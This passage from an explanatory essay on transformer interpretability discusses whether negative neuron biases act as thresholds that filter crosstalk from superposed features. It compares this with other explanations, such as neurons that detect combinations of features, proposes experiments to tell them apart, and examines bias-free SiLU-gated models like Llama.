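Earlier work measured biases, and more recent work has examined when neurons fire and what makes them fire. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that the first and last layers of ReLU transformers had nearly opposite sparsity patterns. The paper suggests this may be because the first layer spreads its features densely over a small space, while the last layer's features are closer to being simply present or absent.

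If that is right, a threshold suits the last layer better, because features that are either 0 or 1 leave a gap for the cut-off. The Pythia results instead pointed to early layers. These results don't contradict each other, since the models and measurements differ, but a pattern from one layer or one type of model may not hold elsewhere.

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) tests how much of a neuron's input matters for its firing by keeping only some of the earlier components that feed into the neuron. The paper ranks these components by how closely their outputs align with the neuron's input weights and how much their activations vary. Keeping a random quarter of the components lowered the AUROC for the neurons' firing to between roughly 0.7 and 0.86, depending on the model. Keeping the top-ranked components instead preserved the firing much better.

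Neurons therefore depend on some inputs more than others. The remaining inputs might be crosstalk that a threshold removes, or they might be too weak to matter even without a threshold. Changing the biases would test this more directly.

### Other reasons for a negative bias

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) themselves suggest that a neuron may need a negative bias because it detects a combination of features. If "social" and "security" each contribute 1 to a neuron's input, it needs a bias of −1 to fire only when both are present, like the neurons in the hand-built network for first and last names. When only one is present, the threshold blocks a genuine signal at full strength. The neuron would need this bias even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

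This is a serious alternative explanation for the Pythia results. The researchers propose that early layers combine tokens into compound words and phrases. That task requires many neurons of this kind, so the negative biases in early layers could result from the task rather than from crosstalk.

One bias can also both detect a combination and filter crosstalk. Suppose crosstalk with a typical size of 0.1 is added to the two words. When only "social" is present, the neuron's score then varies slightly around 1. A threshold of 1 would let half of these cases through, though with small outputs, while a threshold of 1.2 would let through only 2.3%. The first 1 of that threshold detects the combination, and the extra 0.2 filters crosstalk.

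Some neurons may also have negative biases because they detect only the upper end of a quantity that is always present to some degree, such as how formal a text is. If this quantity follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a neuron that should fire for the top 2% needs a bias of about −2. This bias filters out weaker values of the same quantity rather than crosstalk. Rarity alone doesn't explain a negative bias, because a feature that contributes 0 when absent needs no threshold if there is no crosstalk.

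A bias may only bring a neuron's average input back to zero, as it does when it cancels average crosstalk in the toy autoencoder. The average input to GELU is therefore more informative than the bias alone. This average was strongly negative for universal neurons, so their biases do more than bring it back to zero.

### Interventions that would tell the explanations apart

To identify what a bias does, researchers would have to change it, or change the crosstalk it is supposed to remove. The main explanations predict different results:

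| Change | If the bias filters crosstalk | If the neuron detects a combination | If it detects the top of a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bias slightly towards zero | The neuron fires on unrelated inputs | It fires on parts of the combination | It fires on slightly weaker cases |
| Remove unrelated features from its input | A bias closer to zero works as well | It still needs nearly the same bias | It still needs nearly the same bias |
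| Retrain with more dimensions but the same features | The bias moves towards zero | The bias changes little | The bias changes little |

The first test is the easiest, but it needs a control because a less negative bias also raises the neuron's average output, and that shift alone may make later layers perform worse. Subtracting the average change from the layer's output would leave only the effect of the additional firing.

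The second test is the most direct because it removes the supposed cause. It requires knowing which features are in the input, and for language models the best available lists come from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders have thresholds and errors of their own, so some crosstalk could remain and some signal could disappear. The bag-of-words autoencoder avoids this problem because its features are known words. Researchers could take a passage, remove every word unrelated to "Christmas", and measure how much closer to zero the best bias becomes.

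Retraining would test the prediction that crosstalk shrinks as a layer gets wider. But neurons in the new network may detect different features, so the comparison would have to match neurons by what they respond to. The method used to find universal neurons could help.

The two studies of language-model neurons changed the neurons' outputs, not their biases. The 2023 study set individual neurons to zero. Removing a neuron that responded to French text raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 2024 study held selected neurons at fixed values to measure their effect on later predictions. These experiments show what a neuron contributes, but they can't show why it needs its bias.

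Samanta and colleagues came closest to testing a bias itself, using toy autoencoders. Restoring one bias brought back most of the detection of a silenced feature, which shows that a bias can control whether a feature passes. These results do not carry over directly to language models, where neurons may detect combinations of features and the true features are unknown.

### Models without biases or ReLUs

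A language model can work without either part of the filter. The feed-forward layers in Meta's Llama, released in 2023, have no biases, so they have no learned constant that could serve directly as a threshold. They also use a smooth function called SiLU instead of a ReLU. Many later open models have a similar design.

They can still get one from their input. If the input always contains the same amount of some fixed direction, a neuron with a negative weight on that direction receives the same negative contribution every time, which acts exactly like a negative bias. If normalization rescales the input, the contribution varies somewhat between inputs. A normalization step that adds an offset supplies a constant more directly, as the formula for the effective bias shows.

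Layers of this type can also reduce crosstalk without any threshold. Each neuron computes two dot products, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) is g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Multiplying the two makes small scores much smaller relative to large ones:

| Both dot products | Output | Share of the output at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 100% |

Crosstalk a tenth the size of the signal therefore produces less than a hundredth of the signal's output. A genuine activation of 0.3 shrinks too, so weak features are again at a disadvantage, although no cut-off removes them. The odd powers in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's autoencoders reduce small scores in a similar way.

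Experiments on speeding up these models give some idea of how much their small activations matter. *R-Sparse* (2025) reports that replacing all activations below a cut-off with zero harms performance, but that using a single constant instead of zero largely restores it. With two constants, one for each of two ranges, the method could replace 90% of the activations.

The exact sizes of most small activations therefore seem to matter little, as one would expect if much of their variation is crosstalk. But their combined contribution matters, so setting them all to zero removes something useful. This contribution varies somewhat because the input determines which neurons fall into each range, so the paper describes the sum as a bias that depends on the data.

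*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) also compensates for activations that a faster model leaves out. It adds a fixed set of learned activations, which the layer's weights turn into a constant that can be stored as an ordinary bias after training. Training a bias directly gave clearly worse results, even though the finished model has the same form. The paper attributes the difference to learning the constant through the existing weights, which keeps the correction within directions the model already uses.

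A model without biases may therefore still have a threshold, and a bias that is present may not have reached its most useful value. To test for crosstalk filtering in models like Llama, researchers would have to measure the inputs that neurons receive when their features are absent, and how much of the crosstalk reaches the neurons' outputs.
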